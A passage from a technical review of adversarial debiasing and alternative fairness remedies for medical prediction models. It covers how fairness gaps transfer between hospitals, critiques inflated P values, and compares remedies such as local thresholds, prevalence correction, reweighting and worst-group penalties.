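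If both models are then used at a hospital where the images are equally good for everyone, the model that recognises group B still raises that group's scores, so it misses 5 percentage points more disease in group A than in group B. The other model has no gap. The better choice would therefore have been the model that encodes ethnicity less, even though it was less fair at the first hospital. The X-ray study doesn't test this explanation, and some models may have transferred badly for other reasons.

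Chance probably also contributes. The Boston test set contained 8,279 images from Black patients, but only about 280 would show a collapsed lung if the condition were as common among them as among all patients. A model can easily look fairest by doing well on those few images by chance. A probe for race uses every image, so it gives a steadier measurement.

A model that encodes little demographic information can still be unfair. A small excess gap shows only that the chosen model was nearly as fair as the oracle, the best model available, and the oracle can itself have a large fairness gap.

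### What the very small P values mean

The published P values look like very strong evidence. They are about 10⁻⁹⁴ for choosing the model that encodes the least demographic information over the one that is fairest at its training hospital, and about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN over standard training. Both come from a rank-sum test, which compares two sets of values by how often a value from one set is lower than a value from the other.

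With 42 values in each set, the smallest P value this test can give is about 10⁻²⁴, even if every value in one set is lower than every value in the other. The published P values are smaller than this only because Yang and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and treated the resamples as separate observations in the test. Resampling is a good way to estimate uncertainty, but it adds no new patients or hospitals. With 10,000 resamples, the same data would have given even smaller P values.

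It is possible to work backwards to a more useful figure. If each set contained 1,000 resampled averages, the P values imply the following:

| Comparison | Published P value | Pairs of resamples with a smaller excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| DANN against standard training | 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 80% |
| Lowest probe accuracy against smallest home gap | 9.60 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 76% |
| Lowest probe AUROC against smallest home gap | 1.95 × 10⁻¹² | 59% |

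These advantages are modest. In an ordinary bootstrap comparison, 76% would correspond to a one-sided P value of about 0.24. Comparing both choices on the same resamples would probably give stronger evidence, since the two choices share much of the chance error. Another reason for caution is that the advantage nearly disappears in the last row, which uses the same idea as the row above with a slightly different measure of encoding.

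The 42 settings aren't independent. The main experiments trained every model on the same Boston images, and 16 of the settings use the Stanford data for testing. The P values therefore don't measure how likely DANN is to be fairer at another hospital, and fairness by race was tested at only one new hospital.

### Where a new gap comes from

Yang and colleagues split the gap at a new hospital into the gap that was already there and the unequal effect of the move. For two groups, 1 and 2, with error rates e₁ and e₂,

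new gap = old gap + (change in e₁ − change in e₂).

One example is a standard model trained at Stanford to predict "No Finding" and then tested in Boston. A false positive here means that the model labelled an ill patient as healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rate was practically the same for women and men. In Boston, it rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The published gap between women and men in Boston is 3.2 points.

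(The published gap at Stanford is −0.1, which would make the total 3.0. The figures agree exactly if women's rate at Stanford was 0.1 higher than men's, so the minus sign may simply follow the opposite convention.)

The error rates at Stanford were already equal, so equalizing them would have achieved nothing here. Nearly the whole gap came from the change of hospital, which affected the groups unequally. Such effects were also an important part of the change in the other combinations the researchers examined.

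The formula doesn't explain why women fared worse. Part of the rise for both sexes may come from the threshold. About 40% of the Boston images had the label "No Finding", compared with 10% at Stanford, so a threshold chosen to maximise F1 in Boston would probably lead the model to label more patients healthy.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out when the unequal effect should be zero. Write x for the model's inputs, Y for the diagnosis, A for the group and h for the hospital. The true positive rate in group a is

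Σ P(x | Y = 1, A = a, hospital h) × P(flag | x),

summed over all possible inputs. The second factor stays the same if the hospital uses the same model and threshold. The true positive rate therefore stays the same if ill patients in group a produce the same kinds of inputs at both hospitals. The same argument applies to well patients and the false positive rate.

The gap in error rates between ethnic groups should stay the same if the new hospital differs only in how common the disease is or in the ethnic mix of its patients. It may change if the hospital uses different scanners or if its patients arrive at a later stage of the disease.

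Schrouff and colleagues tested these conditions on a model that identified skin diseases from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a US service and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted the model as accurate on a case if its top three predictions included the right diagnosis. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US data and 12.86 on the Colombian data.

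The Colombian patients were older, and three of the 27 disease categories were significantly more or less common among them, even after adjustment for age and sex. The photographs also differed between the two patient groups, even for the same diagnosis. Because of these differences, none of the conditions for keeping a model fair held.

#### When a correction makes the new gap worse

In another experiment, Schrouff and colleagues moved a model between wards of a single Boston hospital. The model used the records of 17,641 patients in general intensive care to predict who would stay for more than three days. The researchers then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units.

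Before any correction, accuracy differed by up to about 7 percentage points between age groups in both general intensive care and the cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the model's outputs, without using an adversary, to equalize error rates across age groups in general intensive care. The difference in accuracy fell to 0.8 points there, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4 points and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

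This probably happened because the original model had favoured different ages in the two settings. It did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in general intensive care but relatively well for them in the cardiac units, so a correction that helped them in the first setting would have added to their advantage in the second. The invented example above illustrates the same problem.

These experiments concern age and used a post-processing correction. But the argument depends only on how the patients' data change, so an adversary that equalizes error rates at one hospital has the same weakness.

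Developers could also train a model against two adversaries, one that predicts the protected attribute and one that predicts the hospital. Schrouff and colleagues discuss a method of this kind and conclude that it would keep a model fair if the new hospital differed only in how the disease appears in the inputs. In practice, hospitals usually differ in other ways as well.

### A benchmark with no clear winner

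MEDFAIR, the imaging benchmark by Zong and colleagues, gives a less favourable picture of adversarial debiasing. The researchers trained more than 7,000 models with 11 methods, three of them adversarial. They ran external tests on two pairs of datasets: the Boston and Stanford chest X-rays, and brain scans from weaker and stronger MRI machines. The brain scans were labelled only with age and sex, so here too the evidence on race comes only from the Boston and Stanford X-rays.

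No method was significantly better than standard training, either on data from the same source as the training data or on external data. Some methods that ranked above standard training on the same-source data ranked below it on the external data. SWAD, which averages a model's weights during training and ignores the patient's group, ranked best for overall accuracy and for the worst-off group, but its lead wasn't significant.

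This doesn't show that all the methods are equally good. Zong and colleagues ranked the methods in each setting and compared their average ranks. If they tested both pairs in both directions with every recorded attribute, there were only ten external settings. With 11 methods and ten settings, two average ranks must differ by nearly five places for the difference to be significant, so a smaller but still useful advantage would not have been significant.

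The two studies also measured fairness differently. Zong and colleagues mainly compared AUROC between groups, whereas Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold. Suppose a model gives every Black patient a risk a tenth lower than it gives an equally ill White patient. The ranking within each group doesn't change, so there is no gap in AUROC, but the model misses more ill Black patients at the same threshold. An adversary could correct this without changing the measure Zong and colleagues used to rank the methods.

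Their statistical test was stricter, however. It treats each combination of dataset and attribute as one observation, so it comes closer to measuring whether a method works in general. The favourable result for DANN would be more convincing if it had passed a similar test.

Even without debiasing, the worst-off group did significantly better when Zong and colleagues chose among standard models by that group's AUROC rather than by overall performance. Overall AUROC was not significantly worse.

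### An ethnicity gap that remained at home

Adversarial debiasing doesn't always work, even on patients from the training hospital. In *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022) trained networks to recognise pneumonia in the Boston X-rays. The standard networks' true positive rate was 0.14 lower for Hispanic or Latino patients than for White patients. With an adversary that took the predictions as input, the gap narrowed only to 0.13, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.71.

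These figures are averages over 20 different splits of the data, and two network designs gave the same result. The standard deviation of the gap after debiasing was 0.05 for one design and 0.07 for the other, so there was clearly a gap, but it is unclear whether the reduction of 0.01 was real. The same method reduced sex bias more effectively, cutting the average gap between men and women from 0.05 to 0.01 or less in networks trained to detect a widened central chest.

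Marcinkevičs and colleagues also trained finished networks further against an adversary, using only the validation images. This left an ethnicity gap of 0.13 or 0.14 on the test images. One of the two designs reached a balanced accuracy of 1.00 on the validation images with no gap, so it had evidently memorised those images. Zietlow and colleagues describe this problem.

The amount of data may explain much of the contrast with the 2024 study. Marcinkevičs and colleagues trained their pneumonia networks on 3,984 images, whereas Yang and colleagues had about 250,000 from the same hospital. The 2024 study also compared different groups, Black and White patients. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that Hispanic ethnicity is harder to detect from an X-ray than sex and that self-reported labels may be noisy, either of which would weaken an adversary.

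Only equalized-odds post-processing closed the ethnicity gap, leaving a difference of at most 0.01 at a balanced accuracy of 0.70. It requires each patient's ethnicity when the model is in use. The researchers didn't test any of these networks at another hospital, so it is unknown whether the correction would have held there.

### Skin images from Brazil and Italy

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) tested an adversarial skin cancer model on data from other countries, although they studied only sex and age. They used seven training mixtures of male and female patients, from all male to all female. On each mixture they trained a standard model, an adversarial one and a "reinforcing" one, which also learns to predict the patient's sex. They repeated the experiment with five random selections of patients and tested every model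 on equal numbers of men and women.

On images from the original archive, adversarial training reduced the AUROC gap between men and women mainly when most of the training patients were women. When most were men, the model still performed better for men.

AUROC fell for all the models on external images, both on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil and on about 1,000 images from Italy taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. On these images, adversarial models trained mostly on women did better for women than for men, which they had not done on the original archive. The differences between the sexes were generally smaller in the Italian images than in the archive. The Brazilian images came from a different type of camera as well as a different country, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

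Raumanns and colleagues report no significance tests, because they had too few runs for reliable ones. They also used different software for the adversarial model and chose the training settings for the standard model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary.

One of the home results shows why that matters. After training on women only, the standard model did better for women than for men, while the adversarial model did equally well for both. But as the researchers point out, an adversary can't learn to tell women from men if it has seen only women. Something other than hiding the patient's sex must have closed the gap, such as the different software, the training settings or chance.

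## How the method compares with simpler remedies

Developers apply adversarial debiasing while they train a model, so a hospital that adopts a finished model can't easily add it. The hospital can instead adjust the model's decision threshold or train the model further on its own patients' data. Developers also have alternatives, such as including the patient's hospital as a model input, changing the training data, or penalising unequal errors directly.

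### Adjusting the model at each hospital

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, studied COVID-19 screening at the same four English hospital groups as the adversarial study. They trained a network at each group and tried three ways of using it at the other three:

- As is: the new hospital changes nothing.
- Local threshold: the hospital runs the model on some of its own past patients and moves the threshold until the model detects 85% of the infected ones.
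- Fine-tuning: the hospital continues the network's training on its own patients, in small steps so that the network keeps most of what it learned elsewhere, and then sets a local threshold.

Each figure in the table is an average over the three networks that came from elsewhere, except in the last column, which is for a network trained only at the hospital group itself.

| Test site | True positive rate, as is | Local threshold | Fine-tuned | AUROC, as is | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, trained locally |
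|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

With a local threshold, the model detected about 46 more of the 384 infected test patients at Portsmouth. Across the four hospital groups, the spread in average true positive rates fell from 0.071 to 0.038 with local thresholds and to 0.027 with fine-tuning. The hospital adversary reduced the corresponding spread only from 0.0200 to 0.0173, but its network had trained on all four groups, so there was much less hospital bias to remove.

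Changing the decision threshold leaves AUROC unchanged, and extra detections usually come with extra false alarms. Fine-tuning can improve AUROC, but the increase was no more than 0.020.

A hospital needs past patients with known diagnoses to set a threshold. Portsmouth had 439 infected patients and Bedfordshire had 30. With only 30 infected patients, the measured true positive rate has a standard error of about 0.065, so the threshold could easily be wrong. Fine-tuning needs more patients, about 590 infected patients at Portsmouth, and also needs the network's weights. Neither adjustment uses ethnicity. Yang and colleagues measured only overall performance, so it is unknown whether either adjustment made detection more equal between ethnic groups.

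The researchers also standardised each test hospital's data separately, replacing a measurement x with

(x − hospital's mean) / hospital's standard deviation.

If a hospital's analyser reads potassium slightly high for everyone, subtracting that hospital's mean removes the error without adversarial training. It also removes real differences between hospitals, because a hospital with sicker patients has a different mean.

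### Correcting for the local disease rate

A simpler adjustment needs only the local disease rate. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, used it in models that predict, before the laboratory result arrives, whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection. They had 7.5 million laboratory results from four US hospital systems. If π is the share of infections that resist the antibiotic, the correction is

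logit(local risk) = logit(model's risk) − logit(π in training) + logit(π at the hospital),

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. For example, suppose 20% of infections were resistant in the training data and 40% are resistant at the new hospital. The correction multiplies the odds of resistance by 2.67, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 53%.

The researchers left out each hospital system in turn and tested the correction there. The average calibration error fell from 0.044 to 0.033 over 20 combinations of model and site. In the five combinations where the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, the error fell from 0.061 to 0.037. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true resistance rate among the test patients, which a real hospital would have to estimate from earlier records.

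Correcting for prevalence assumes that cases look the same at every hospital and differ only in how common they are. Hospitals can test this by measuring the true positive rate at the original threshold, which should not change if the assumption holds. In the COVID-19 study, the developers aimed for a true positive rate of 0.85, but the rate at Portsmouth was 0.672, so prevalence can't have been the only difference.

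### A separate threshold for each ethnic group

A hospital can also set a separate risk threshold for each group. In the notation of *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, the model flags a patient from group a if the patient's predicted risk is at least τₐ.

In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues adjusted thresholds for two models at NYC Health + Hospitals, New York's public hospital system. They set thresholds by race and ethnicity in an asthma model, and by insurance type in a readmission model. They wanted to bring every group's gap below 5 percentage points while keeping the loss of accuracy under 10% and the change in the number of alerts under 20%. Separate thresholds met all three targets, but another method, which changes only decisions close to the threshold, did not.

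Setting a separate threshold for each group also works less well when groups are small. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, separate thresholds reduced performance in the smaller groups, probably because the researchers chose those thresholds using too few patients. The hospital must also accept that two patients from different groups may get different decisions despite having the same score.

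### Telling the model which hospital it is in

Developers can give the model the hospital's identity as an input instead of hiding it, so that the model can learn a different rule for each hospital. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models on pooled data from all four hospital systems, with and without this input. The median difference in AUROC was less than 0.001.

The same rule may work at all four systems, or the other inputs, which fill up to 610 columns, may already reveal the hospital. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers didn't use the hospital as an input in the models they released, because those models would have no learned value for a hospital that supplied no training data.

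They also tried GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, treating each hospital as a group. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, its median AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.720 for simple pooling. GroupDRO had done better on chest X-rays, where it closed an age gap at the home hospital as effectively as an adversary did.

The benefit of pooling itself is less clear. Models trained only at Stanford sometimes did much worse elsewhere. For the antibiotic vancomycin, the AUROC dropped from 0.838 to 0.738 at a hospital system in North Carolina. But the researchers tested the Stanford models on every patient at the other sites and the pooled models on only a fifth of them. At Mass General Brigham, the median test set had 18,869 cultures for the Stanford models and 3,729 for the pooled ones. Part of any difference could therefore come from which patients were tested. Comparisons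 between pooled methods don't have this problem because they used the same test data.

AUROC fell by about 0.04 when the researchers trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, a bigger difference than any between the pooled methods. They had no data on race or ethnicity, so the study is evidence about hospital bias only.

### Adding patients or giving them more weight

The obvious remedy for a model trained on too few patients from one ethnic group is to add more, but they often have to come from another hospital. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using 12 US hospitals from an intensive-care database. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, then added 1,000 from another hospital. At one hospital, the additions improved accuracy for Black and White patients but reduced it for patients of "other"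 ethnicity.

It was hard to predict which hospital's data would help a group if added. Choosing the hospital with the largest number or share of patients from that group didn't reliably work, and neither did choosing the one with the most similar patients. A better guide was the difference between the share of the group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If a model flags 30% of a group and only 10% have the outcome, at least 20% of its predictions for that group are wrong. Extra data that bring these shares closer together can therefore raise accuracy, although changing the model's threshold might do the same with less effort.

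These results are noisy. Each test used 400 patients, and only about 5% of patients at the example hospital were of "other" ethnicity, so one patient could change that group's accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues also recommend recalibrating the model after adding data, partly because they say it improves the worst outcomes, but their figures show this improvement only for White patients. With recalibration, the worst addition lowered accuracy by 5.9 points instead of 4.1 for Black patients, and by 13.0 instead of 3.4 for "other" patients.

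Developers who can't find more patients can give the existing ones more weight. To make every group count equally, they multiply each patient's loss by

w = N / (K × Nₐ),

where N is the number of patients, K the number of groups and Nₐ the size of the patient's group. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested such weights in models that predict death in hospital from heart failure. Their Boston data contained 29,614 hospital stays by White patients and 45 by Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. With equal group weights, each of the 45 would count as much as 658 White patients, and the model would learn that group's risk of death from about six deaths.

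Kumar and Rose also repeated records from small groups and generated synthetic ones. They trained models on the Boston data or on Stanford data from 2016 to 2019 and tested them on Stanford data from 2021 to 2024. None of the methods consistently raised AUROC within ethnic groups, either over time at Stanford or from Boston to Stanford. In simulations, weighting and repetition helped a small group only if its inputs predicted the outcome differently from the majority's. Otherwise the model could already learn the right relationship from the majority's data, and the extra weight added noise.

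The classification threshold was a bigger problem than the balance between groups. About 5% of the Stanford patients died, so a threshold that maximises accuracy flags almost nobody. The Stanford-trained models detected fewer than 5% of the deaths before the researchers changed the data. Weighting and repetition raised the true positive rate by up to 15 percentage points in some groups for one type of model, but other gains depended on the threshold.

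Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, found a similar problem in models that predict death in intensive care. With weighting, the median true positive rate was about 0.15 to 0.45 across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods. False alarms almost disappeared, and AUROC stayed high. A lower threshold might therefore have caught many of the missed deaths, but the researchers kept it at 0.5 for every method.

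### Changing the images

Distorting medical images can make a patient's race harder for a model to recognise. In 2024, Wang and colleagues randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays. The AUROC for recognising Black patients fell from 0.95 to 0.83, while the average AUROC for detecting disease fell only from 0.744 to 0.724.

However, the average difference in error rates between racial groups hardly changed, from 0.055 to 0.052, and the 95% interval for the first figure ran from 0.010 to 0.100. Race became much harder to recognise without a clear gain in fairness, and the same could happen with adversarial debiasing. The simpler method's main advantage is that it needs no demographic labels. It also doesn't require retraining, since a hospital can average a finished model's predictions over 12 distorted copies of each image. This reduced the difference in error rates to 0.047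 but increased the difference in precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, from 0.044 to 0.060.

Developers can also add synthetic images to the training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) did this with chest X-rays in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* and cut the racial gap in AUROC by 31.7% on images from the same source as the training data. Their outside dataset had no race labels, so they could not check whether the gap narrowed there too.

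### Penalising errors in the worst-off group

The closest competitor to an adversary is a penalty that measures unequal errors directly. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, look in each training batch for the group whose ill patients have the lowest average predicted risk. With ℓ for the logit of a patient's risk, they add this penalty to the loss whenever it is above zero:

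ln Σ exp(ℓ) over all well patients + ln Σ exp(−ℓ) over ill patients in the worst-off group.

The first term is close to the highest score among well patients, and the second is close to the negative of the lowest score among the group's ill patients. Training can therefore lower the penalty by raising those ill patients' scores above the well patients' scores. A second penalty does the reverse for the group whose well patients have the highest average risk. The search covers age, race and sex together.

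The researchers compared methods on about 82,000 chest X-rays and 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma. They measured disparity by dividing the lowest true positive rate by the highest, doing the same for false positive rates, and subtracting the average of the two ratios from 1. For the invented screening test, with true positive rates of 0.90 and 0.75 and false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.30, the disparity is 0.25.

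| Method | Racial disparity, X-rays | Change in AUROC | Racial disparity, eye scans | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.316 | – | 0.398 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.226 | −0.008 | 0.352 | −0.011 |
| Adversary | 0.203 | −0.010 | 0.304 | −0.008 |
| Worst-group penalty | 0.174 | −0.007 | 0.249 | −0.006 |

The adversary did well, and the penalty did slightly better. But on X-rays the standard errors were 0.054 for the adversary and 0.042 for the penalty, so the penalty's advantage there could be chance. The adversary had the lower disparity between the sexes on X-rays, 0.044 compared with 0.054. Kurian and colleagues did not test any of the models at another hospital.

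The penalty avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but it still works poorly with small groups. Each batch had 64 images, about a fifth of them positive for any one disease. A group that supplied a tenth of the images would have about one ill patient per batch, so chance would often decide which group looked worst off. Reinforcement learning, which also changes the objective, equalised detection rates better than adversarial training in most of the COVID-19 tests, but usually with more false alarms.

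### What an adversary needs

The table compares what each remedy requires. "Group" means whichever label the developers want to protect.

| Remedy | Group of each training patient | Ethnicity at the bedside | Diagnosed patients from the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Correction for disease rate | No | No | Only the disease rate |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes, preferably hundreds of ill patients |
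| Threshold for each ethnic group | No | Yes | Yes, from every group |
| Hospital as an input | Yes | No | Yes, in the training data |
| Weighting small groups | Yes | No | No |
| Distorting images | No | No | No |
| Worst-group penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Adversary | Yes | No | No |

Developers nearly always know which hospital a patient attended, but ethnicity is often missing. Of the 701 infected patients in Oxford's first wave, 128 (18%) had no stated ethnicity. Developers could use these patients to train the predictor and leave them out of the adversary's loss, but that would leave fewer cases for training the adversary. The Oxford data already included few Black and South Asian patients with COVID-19.

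Developers also have to choose a fairness criterion before they train an adversary. If they later decide that missed cases matter more than false alarms, they have to retrain the model, whereas a hospital that uses separate thresholds can adjust them without retraining.

The practical advantage of adversarial training is that the finished model doesn't need a patient's ethnicity, so it works even when the patient is unconscious or prefers not to state it. The hospital still needs ethnicity for a sample of patients to check whether any of these remedies has worked.

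### A worked choice for one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to adopt an outside screening model that detected 90% of ill patients where its developers tested it. The disease rate was 5% in the training data and is 12% at the hospital. The hospital first runs the model on 2,000 past patients. Of these, 200 White patients and 40 South Asian patients were ill.

At the original threshold, the model detects 150 of the White patients and 24 of the South Asian ones, or 73% of all 240. The higher disease rate can't explain this fall, so the measurements or the patients must also differ. The hospital first checks the units, devices and missing values, and standardises its data. If that doesn't help, it lowers the threshold until the model detects 216 patients, or 90% again, but this raises the false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.30. If the hospital can't handle that many false alarms, it needs a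 better ranking of patients, and fine-tuning is the next step.

With the new threshold, the model detects 184 of the 200 White patients (0.92) and 32 of the 40 South Asian patients (0.80). The gap of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.07, and five more detections would close it. The hospital should therefore collect more cases before it concludes that the gap is real. If the gap persists, the right remedy depends on the cause:

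- Faulty measurement: if a device such as a pulse oximeter is less accurate on darker skin, the hospital should use a better device or a confirmatory blood test. A separate threshold can compensate in the meantime.
- Faulty labels: if doctors have missed more cases in one group, the hospital should test a random sample of patients and correct the records. Weights, thresholds and adversaries that rely on the same records would leave the missed cases hidden.
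- Too few training patients: if the disease looks different in a group that the model has rarely seen, the developers should add patients from that group, ideally from this hospital, and check the effect on every group.
- Different disease rates: the hospital has to decide whether accurate risks or equal error rates matter more. Separate thresholds can equalise the true positive rates while leaving the risk estimates unchanged.
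- A shortcut: if the model relies on a sign of ethnicity or hospital that has no stable link to the disease, an adversary that compares patients with the same diagnosis is a suitable remedy.

The hospital can't train a hospital adversary on its own data, because all its patients have the same hospital label. It would have to ask the developers, who have data from several hospitals, for a debiased version of the model. It would then compare that version with the original on its own patients, using a local threshold for each.
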